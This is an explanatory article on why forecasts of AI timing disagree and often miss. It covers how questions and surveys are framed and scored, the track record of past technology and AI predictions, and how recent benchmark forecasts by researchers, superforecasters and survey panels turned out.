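# Why forecasts of AI timing are unreliable, and why investment analysts and researchers disagree about when

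## What a forecast of AI timing says and how it is scored

A forecast of AI timing is a prediction of when artificial intelligence will be able to do some stated thing, or of when its use will change the economy. Forecasters include AI researchers, company executives, economists, investment analysts and users of public forecasting websites. Many forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats people at most mental work, though nearly every forecaster defines it a little differently.

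Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites leaders of AI companies who put AGI one to four years away, the forecasting site Metaculus at about 2033, and a 2023 survey of AI researchers with a median answer of 2047. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but a good deal of it comes from people forecasting different things.

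### Five events

Take an AI that handles insurance claims. "AI has arrived in insurance" could mean any of these:

1. A system can do the task at all, perhaps only inside the company that built it.
2. It does the task cheaply and reliably enough to compete with a person.
3. Insurers adopt it, which means changing how their staff work.
4. AI companies earn revenue from it.
5. National productivity rises: the official statistics show more output per hour worked.

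The events may not happen strictly in this order. An AI company can earn a lot from customers who are still experimenting, so the fourth event may well come before much of the third. A capability forecast concerns the first two events, and an economic forecast concerns the other three. Sarma and colleagues use three stages instead: the capability exists, people deploy it, and society changes. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

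Forecasts often combine different kinds of criteria, such as capability and cost. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI specialists, economists and other forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports one round of that survey, defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful mental tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system's running cost can be at most five times that of the equivalent human labour. A system could therefore qualify as AGI while costing four times as much as a clerk, though few firms would buy it for clerical work.

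Other LEAP questions concern adoption directly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. Neither of these forecasts can be derived from the other.

### A date is one point on a distribution

A forecast like "AGI in 2036" almost always summarizes a probability distribution, which assigns some chance to each coming year and the remainder to "much later or never". The quoted date is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

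Here are two invented forecasters, with the probability each gives that some AI milestone will have happened by the end of the year shown.

| By the end of | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 5% | 30% |
| 2032 | 20% | 40% |
| 2036 | 50% | 50% |
| 2040 | 80% | 58% |
| 2050 | 97% | 70% |

Ana and Ben both have a median date of 2036, but for different reasons. Ana thinks the milestone needs about a decade of steady work, while Ben thinks that either current methods will reach it soon or something important is missing and the wait could be very long. Ben's probability that it arrives in the next three years is six times Ana's. A firm deciding whether to sign a three-year contract needs to know that probability and can't get it from the median date.

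LEAP's AGI forecast shows how easily a headline date loses the rest of the distribution. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Supposing that this happens, the median expert dated it to 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The Forecasting Research Institute headlined the result as a median forecast of 2050. The 2050 figure, however, applies only inside the 80%. Multiplying through gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even-odds date falls somewhere in the later 2050s. (This is rough, since the medians of several separate answers need not add up to any one person's beliefs.)

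### Scoring

Once the deadline in a forecast has passed, anyone can score it. The usual measure is the Brier score: take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time. For Ana's and Ben's forecasts about the end of 2029:

- If the milestone happens: Ana (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90, Ben (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49.
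- If it does not: Ana (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025, Ben (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09.

Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It also gives Ben no reason to exaggerate or hedge. If he believes 30% but reports q, his expected score is (q − 0.3)² + 0.21, which is lowest when q is 0.3.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a hundred events a 30% chance each, about thirty of them should happen. A well-calibrated forecaster may still not be very useful, since quoting the long-run average chance of rain every morning is enough to be well calibrated. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for giving rain a higher probability on wet days than on dry ones.

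Neither measure is very informative about a single forecast. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see the median date pass without the milestone half the time. A few years without the milestone usually provide little evidence about whose forecast is better, though an early arrival can provide much more. Suppose a reader trusts Ana and Ben equally, and three years later 2029 ends without the milestone. Ana had given that outcome 95% and Ben 70%, so the odds are now 95 to 70 in Ana's favour, and the reader's probability that she has the better picture should rise from 50% to 58%. Had the milestone arrived, the odds would have moved to 30 to 5 in Ben's favour, or 86%.

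Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of bias than a single miss, but in AI they may share one cause. One unexpectedly good model can settle a dozen questions in a week, and a forecaster who gets them all wrong has arguably made only one mistake.

Forecasts of AGI have no track record to score. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Metaculus users have been well calibrated on resolved questions, but those were mostly short-range and well specified, so this accuracy may not carry over to AGI. The same is true of superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Murphy and colleagues drew most of theirs from the top 2% of entrants in a US intelligence-funded tournament on geopolitical questions. LEAP's near-term questions are more promising because panelists will see them resolve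 within months or a few years.

### Most likely, median and fastest possible

The most likely year for an AI milestone can be many years earlier than the median date. Suppose a forecaster thinks that from 2027 onwards there is a 10% chance each year that the milestone happens, if it has not happened already. The most likely year is then 2027, at 10%, because 2028 gets only 9% (10% of the remaining 90%) and each later year gets less. The median is 2033, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. The average date is 2036. The same beliefs therefore give three correctly calculated dates spread over nine years. Simulations of AI progress such as the AI Futures Model produce whole distributions, so it is worth checking which of the three dates a headline reports.

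Some dates also depend on assumptions. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reproduces the instructions from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large survey of AI researchers with rounds in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The organisers told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and, for one of the two main questions, to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. These instructions are reasonable, but they mean that the answers are not forecasts of what will happen. If a respondent gives 50% by 2045 assuming no disruption, and sees a 20% chance of a war or chip embargo that would delay the event past 2045, the unconditional forecast for 2045 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%.

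In a scenario where everything goes as fast as is technically feasible, money never runs short and every data centre opens on time. A date from such a scenario is best read as close to the earliest plausible one, and a reader who treats it as a median will expect events too soon.

### The "rapid progress" question

One LEAP result shows that even specialists can confuse these distinctions. In the first LEAP report, published in November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" progress scenario, the one of three closest to what the heads of AI companies predict. But the organisers had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description, not how likely rapid progress was.

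In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal found that the survey's report had mixed up three similar but distinct questions. The main text described the chance that progress will be rapid. A footnote described the chance that the panel will pick "rapid". The survey asked what share of panelists will pick "rapid".

Forecasters who all give rapid progress a 23% chance can submit different numbers, depending on the question, how they expect the panel to vote, and the scoring rule. One question might be whether the panel will declare progress "rapid". A forecaster who thinks the panel would recognise rapid progress 90% of the time, and would wrongly declare it 20% of the time when progress is not rapid, should answer 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. Another question might be what share of panelists will choose "rapid". A second forecaster might expect 85% of them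 to do so if progress is rapid and 15% if it is not. If the organisers score by squared error, as LEAP does, this forecaster's best answer is the average of those two shares weighted by their chances, or 31%. If they scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 15%.

The same answer can also reflect different beliefs. A respondent who answered "23%" would believe rapid progress had only about an 11% chance if they held that second view of the panel, but a 23% chance if they expected the panel to be unanimous and correct. Some respondents probably misread the question and gave their own probability, as at least one superforecaster admitted doing. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of which described the scenarios. There seems to be no way to tell from the panel's answers what it believed.

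The LEAP team's odd wording was reasonable because it lets them eventually score the question. No official statistic will measure whether AI progress was "rapid", but votes can be counted. After the criticism, the team corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. They also argued that the error did not greatly affect the results, because each of the report's five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal calls that a fair point and notes that this was only one of 18 questions, but replies that it was the closest to what most readers want to know. titotal suggests asking for the plain probability as well as the scoreable version.

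Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the error, raised a separate problem in a comment on the post. Even the "slow" scenario has household robots loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030. Panelists who expected less than that had no option to choose, and the range of options may have shifted everyone's answers towards faster progress.

### Combining many forecasts into one date

A survey also requires combining hundreds of answers into a single curve. Respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI each gave three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI reaching a milestone. Earlier analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski redid the 2023 analysis to see which of these choices affected the result.

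Errors in curve fitting barely changed the result across the whole sample, although some individual fits were very poor. The standard curve has two adjustable parameters, so it cannot pass through every set of three points. In one fit, a respondent's 90% became 99.98%.

The choice of average matters more. Suppose five people put the chance of reaching a milestone by 2040 at 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 90%. The mean is about 20% and the median is 2%. For a much later year, the same five might say 5%, 90%, 95%, 99% and 100%, which puts the mean (78%) below the median (95%). Adamczewski found this pattern in every milestone he plotted, with the median below the mean for earlier years and above it for later ones. He prefers the median, mostly for convenience, but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

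The choice of which questions to average has the largest effect. The organisers asked some respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. Logically, the two questions should get almost the same answer.

| How Adamczewski's analysis combines the answers | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
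| Occupations only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The published median for occupations is 2116, slightly later than in his table. The mean does not reach 80% until 2843 because a sizeable minority of respondents put the probability near zero for centuries. Switching from mean to median barely changes the 50% date within either question, so the move from 2047 to 2073 comes mainly from the pooling.

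The form of the question also affects the answer. Respondents asked for the year by which the tasks milestone was 50% likely gave a median of 20 years (2043). Among those asked for the probability by a fixed year, the median reached 50% only at 40 years (2063).

Adamczewski therefore advises against reporting a single median year. He suggests saying instead that the surveyed experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 and will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. Where there is room, he would add how much the respondents disagreed. For 2048, the middle half of them gave chances ranging from 1% to 60%. Among the first 20 papers he found citing the 2023 survey, seven gave one of its headline dates. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, which is the earlier one, and none gave only the date for occupations.

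## The record of older technology forecasts

Today's AGI forecasts have not come due, but plenty of older technology forecasts have, and several researchers have gone back to check them.

### A hundred innovations by 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" down to "What?", and about 45 of the hundred averaged "Okay" or better. Cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business were rated among the highest, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the lowest. The futurist Andy Hines later rated the list himself and counted 49% of the forecasts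 as correct and another 25% as close.

Whether 45% is a bad result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, which is somewhat ambiguous. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, found evidence of their confidence in their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That implies probabilities of up to 83%, so they presumably considered the first hundred more likely still. If they gave each of those a 90% chance, their Brier score was about 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by assigning 50% to every forecast.

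Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with 50% or less in every other field. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, came to much the same view of Kahn and Wiener's work. He writes that anyone in 1966 who projected the recent pace of progress forward would have expected far more than happened in materials, transport and drugs, and too little only in electronics. He adds that automated grocery stores had become feasible but nobody wanted them.

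Albright advises forecasters to look for sustained trends in the underlying technologies. When costs keep falling, more people can afford to experiment, and their work helps keep the trend going.

### Method, horizon and field

Two later studies from one US consultancy used larger samples. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, analysed about 300 technology forecasts. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, collected 761 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, on subjects from population to space technology, and could check 435. A forecast with a single date counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of that date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. Of the 435 forecasts checked, 152 (35%)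 succeeded.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

(Two further methods had only 15 forecasts between them.)

Fye and colleagues also found quantitative methods more accurate than qualitative ones. The low score for experts is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single RAND exercise in 1964. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. But in Mullins's sample, only a third of the events that experts predicted happened at all, compared with two-thirds for quantitative trend analysis.

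Mullins's study does not support its conclusion that every forecasting method beats guessing. Mullins estimates that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, and the experts scored below that. The statistical test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing.

Fye and colleagues found that shorter-term forecasts were more accurate, but Mullins found almost no difference: 34% of forecasts succeeded at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. However, the scoring rule allows a larger error for longer forecasts, so a 30-year forecast can miss by nine years and still count as a success. Mullins estimates that a random guess would succeed 12% of the time at ten years and 32% of the time at 30. The ten-year forecasts therefore did much better than guessing, while the longest ones probably did not do much better. Even this comparison is uncertain, since Muehlhauser,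 who commissioned the study, writes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he doesn't find its random-guess baseline convincing.

Both studies found that forecasters were as likely to be too early as too late. This is a little misleading, at least for Mullins's sample, because an error in years can be calculated only if the event happened. Mullins could calculate one for 236 of the 423 forecasts in the main analysis. Many of the rest predicted something that still had not happened, and leaving them out hides a good deal of optimism. This is clearest for the 1964 experts, because most of what they predicted never happened, while what did happen came about six years sooner than they expected, on average.

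Forecasts about the economy did worst, at 18%, compared with 37% for technology and 41% for population. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that older American predictions were less accurate about the effects of a technology than about the technology itself. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were coming true, and specialists were no better than anyone else at forecasting their own field.

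### How far to trust a trend

Since trend analysis did best, it would help to know how wrong a trend is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out for the cost of technologies. They use the natural logarithm of cost, because a technology that gets cheaper by the same percentage every year then follows a straight line. In their model the log cost changes each year by a steady amount, the drift (μ), plus a random shock:

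log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. After a bad year, progress continues from wherever the technology ended up rather than returning to the old trend line, so forecast errors accumulate.

To make a forecast, take the average yearly change over the past m years as the drift, and call the typical size (standard deviation) of a shock K. The central forecast for τ years ahead is today's log cost plus μτ. The standard deviation of the error is roughly

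K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from the shocks that pile up along the way. The second, τ²/m, comes from having estimated the drift from limited data, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. In practice one year's shock also tends to carry over into the next. Farmer and Lafond measure this with a parameter θ, which they estimate at 0.63, and replace τ + τ²/m under the square root with

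[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

Their example is the solar panel, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. With 33 years of price changes they estimated μ at −0.10 and K at 0.15. For 2025, τ is 12 and the simple formula gives a standard deviation of 0.61, which the correction raises to 0.82. The central forecast is $0.82 × e^(−1.2), or $0.25. Going two standard deviations either way means multiplying or dividing by about five. The same steps for other years give:

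| Year | Central forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
| 2025 | $0.25 | $0.05 to $1.27 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

These ranges also imply errors in dates. Solar's log cost falls by 0.10 in an average year, so one standard deviation in 2025 equals about eight years of progress. For transistors, with a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24, the same calculation for a forecast twelve years ahead gives between two and three years. This may partly explain why Kahn and Wiener did so well on computers.

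Farmer and Lafond tested the method by making forecasts from past dates using only earlier data. They made over 6,000 such forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, and the errors grew about as fast as the formula predicts. There was some sign that progress was slower than forecast at the longer horizons. However, they had first dropped 13 of the original 66 technologies because their costs were not clearly falling over the whole record. One of these was nuclear power, which got more expensive. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known to leave it out, so the forecast ranges are probably too narrow for a technology chosen in advance.

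Forecasters can also use Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative production instead of time, but this doesn't seem to help much. In the follow-up study *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### Predictions of human-level AI

For most of AI's history, forecasters had no comparable data series for machine intelligence. Some used computing power instead, and predicted that human-level AI would arrive in the year computers matched an estimate of the brain's capacity. Forecasters can use cost trends to estimate when that hardware will be available, but they still have to show that it is enough to produce human-level AI.

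Other forecasts relied on judgement. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), a 1957 address by two pioneers of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs by then, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 40 years after the address. The course page *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* lists two more claims from the following decade. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be "substantially" solved "within a generation". Simon was clearly wrong about 1985. Minsky's deadline was less precise, but he was also too early on any ordinary reading of "a generation".

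The outcome is harder to judge for self-driving cars. In December 2012, the US National Intelligence Council included them in its forecasts for 2030 (The Washington Times, 2012). Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. The forecast came true about ten years early if it meant that such cars would exist, but if it meant that most people would travel in one, it is still open and looks unlikely.

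In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and they reduced each of the 95 to a single year. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. About a third of the predictions they labelled "expert" (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they labelled "non-expert". The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They found little support for the joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

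Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts predict AI timing no better than anyone else, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

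Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by type of person. People working specifically on AGI put 54% of their predictions 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The data are very sparse, but the choice of whom to ask seems to matter a lot. Separately, the group of failed predictions used for comparison is biased toward short-range predictions, because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date was earlier than that.

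The error does not affect Armstrong and Sotala's other argument. They distinguish work that mostly takes effort, which project managers can often schedule, from work that needs a new idea. Their example of the second kind is solving the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem from 1859. They note that mathematicians seldom try to predict when such problems will be solved. A forecast that depends on a new idea therefore needs a much wider range of dates.

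### Should forecasters today correct for this record?

In a separate study of past AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) asked whether people should adjust their current views to account for earlier hype. An obvious adjustment would be to move today's forecast dates later.

The best-known predictions are a poor sample of past forecasts. People still quote Simon because he was so confident and so wrong. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the early 1970s apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014, but hardly anyone quotes them. The examples of people underestimating technology are also anecdotes. Odlyzko, in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, points out that people underestimated both computers and mobile phones. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, admits he thought several people he writes about were making a bad bet when they devoted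 their careers to AI.

Old forecasts are also hard to score. The RAND experts of 1964 forecast "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asks whether a program that could only play chess would count. Past forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so one can't tell from a miss whether they were overconfident or had named one possibility among several.

A more serious problem, which even a perfect sample and precise wording wouldn't fix, is that a prediction that is too early fails before the event, while one that is too late can't be shown to be wrong until the event happens. Suppose that in 1975 ten people predict a milestone, each choosing a different date at ten-year intervals from 1985 to 2075, and that it arrives in 2030. As a group they are unbiased, with five too early and five too late. At the end of 2026, however, only the five early predictions have failed. Similarly,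 in 1996 all the failed predictions of a computer chess champion had been too early, and the people who thought it would never happen still looked sensible.

Until AGI arrives, we should expect a string of forecasts that turn out too early, whether or not forecasters are biased. These misses still count somewhat against people who were confident of early dates, but much less against a new forecast based on different evidence. The record is a better reason to widen the range around a date, in both directions, than to move the date itself.

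How much the old misses should count also depends on whether forecasters have learned anything since. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that, apart from the very oldest, older and newer predictions have fairly similar distributions, and treats this as weak evidence that new information has little effect on predictions. The surveys and forecasting tournaments held since 2016 allow a better test because they asked many people precise questions, and some of the answers can now be checked.

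## How forecasts of AI capabilities since 2016 turned out

### Surveys of AI researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI has the longest record. Besides the broad questions about every task and every occupation, its organisers asked researchers who had published at leading conferences when AI would manage narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or winning at poker. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give these 50% dates for the two broad questions:

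| Round | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Nobody can tell yet how accurate these dates are, but the wording of the question has clearly affected them more than developments between surveys have. The gap between the two columns is never less than 69 years, while the largest change from one round to the next is 48 years. Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what explains the gap. One difference they mention is that the group asked about occupations had to estimate when several specific jobs would be automated before answering.

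The 2023 survey also produced a third estimate by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they joined it. Extrapolating from their answers gives a median of 19 years until human-level performance, compared with 24 years for "every task" and 93 for "every occupation".

Forecasts for narrower tasks are easier to check. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Scott Alexander checked the 32 tasks from the 2016 round and found the researchers about as likely to have been too early as too late. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which he graded as exactly right. Only one task fell outside their 90% range. They had been confident that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2023, and it had not.

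The 2022 round looks much worse. By the time Alexander scored it, AI had done nine of the 32 tasks, eight of them before the date by which the researchers saw even a 10% chance. If their answers had been well calibrated, one would expect about three of the 32 at most to come that early. All nine also came earlier than the median forecast, but that means little on its own, because every median was 2024 or later and so no forecast could yet have proved too early.

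Some of the nine milestones had been reached before the 2022 survey. A program beat top poker players in 2019, but respondents expected this in 2027. Alexander allows that they may have suspected a trick question, but that can't explain their errors on the milestones reached later. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five more milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

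Alexander thinks many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. If they did only that, every forecast date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. The dates would not have changed if respondents had held firm views and seen no news. The median task's date moved three years later. If Alexander is right, the 2016 researchers were partly lucky, because "medium-hard" tasks were in fact five to ten years away when they answered.

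### A famous open problem in mathematics

For 2023 the organisers added a much harder task, in which an AI had to solve a long-standing problem from a list without further human input. The list included problems such as the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous ones, each with a million-dollar prize). VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the expected wait as 27 years, or until 2050. The organisers ran another round in December 2024, with over 1,000 researchers. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) gives the median answer as about 2054. The wait had grown slightly, to about 30 years, although AI had progressed rapidly in the 14 months between the rounds.

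AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, 21 months after that survey. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years, but by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

An early arrival doesn't by itself refute a median date, but this one was very early. Suppose a respondent gave a 50% chance of arrival within 30 years and thought the chance was the same every year. That implies about 2.3% a year, or 4% over the first 21 months. Respondents who expected the yearly chance to grow as AI improved would have given those months an even lower chance.

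LEAP's panelists came closer, though their question had a lower bar because substantial help from an AI was enough. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, and Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the panel's results gives 20% by 2030. Todd, a panelist, estimated 7% by the end of 2027 and calls that estimate "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the result. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

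### What superforecasters expected

Unlike AI researchers, professional forecasters are trained to make predictions, but they also did poorly in an early test. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on several benchmarks. They expected the best model to score about 13% by mid-2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but it scored about 50%. Their forecasts were also too low for MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, but too high for a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

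The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was much larger. In 2022 it brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts, who answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that have resolved. For AI, the two groups had given these probabilities to what then happened:

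| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Neither group forecast the four outcomes well, but the experts did better on each. The same run of better language models led to all four outcomes, so they are not independent. Treated as a single surprise of average size, they favour the experts by about 3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios as if the outcomes were independent would give about 65 to 1.

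The experts' better score on AI may owe as much to general optimism about technology as to any insight into AI. They expected more progress than superforecasters on the climate questions too, and there they were less accurate. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups' forecasts for capturing carbon dioxide from the air were far too high, and the experts were again further off.

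The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Such rules work well for rare events and slow-moving quantities, which many of the questions concerned. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the medians didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

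Forecasters on Metaculus also seem to find AI harder than other subjects. Alexander cites forecaster Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions. Metaculus users beat a simple rule based on past frequencies by 1.25 points over all questions, but by only 0.88 points on the 56 about AI. Alexander notes that Metaculus may just ask harder questions about AI.

### A survey that was about right

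Around the turn of 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress over the coming year, and 421 did. They were an unusual group. The research organisation Epoch AI, which analysed the results, found that most were early in their careers and that half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
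|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The first two forecasts were almost exactly right. Scores on Cybench rose by 47 points instead of the expected 27, and scores on OSWorld rose by 48 instead of 36. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it based that on a result of 66.3%, which was later corrected. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose only a little more than half as far as the forecasters expected.

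Forecasts for Cybench were wrong partly because respondents misjudged AI companies. Many thought the companies would hesitate to publish high scores, because skill at hacking would invite scrutiny.

The FrontierMath result is less impressive than it looks. The best score was 2% when the survey opened. In December 2024, while the survey was still running, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had reached 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts. The 40% median therefore depends heavily on the late answers, and the same people's median a month earlier would have been far too low.

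AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The weapons question accounts for most of the error, because respondents had underestimated how much a model could help someone without expert training.

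Respondents' forecasts outside the benchmarks erred in both directions. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They underestimated the revenue of AI companies by about half.

### LEAP on benchmarks and time horizons

The LEAP panel began later and did worse on the same mathematics benchmark. Todd, who joined in August 2025, forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts, and would not reach 97% until 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, which tests competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the average panelist's forecast, and AI reached 53% a year before that date.

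AI Digest's respondents gave a higher figure for an earlier date, and they answered months before LEAP's panelists did. The choice of respondents seems to have mattered more than how much information was available to them. Todd blames his own misses on two mistakes. He placed his forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He also assumed that scores rise by a steady number of points, but when a benchmark is new, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

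A more recent LEAP question was about time horizons. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures an AI's time horizon as the length of software task it completes at a given success rate, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled person. In spring 2026 the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to forecast the longest by the end of the year, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

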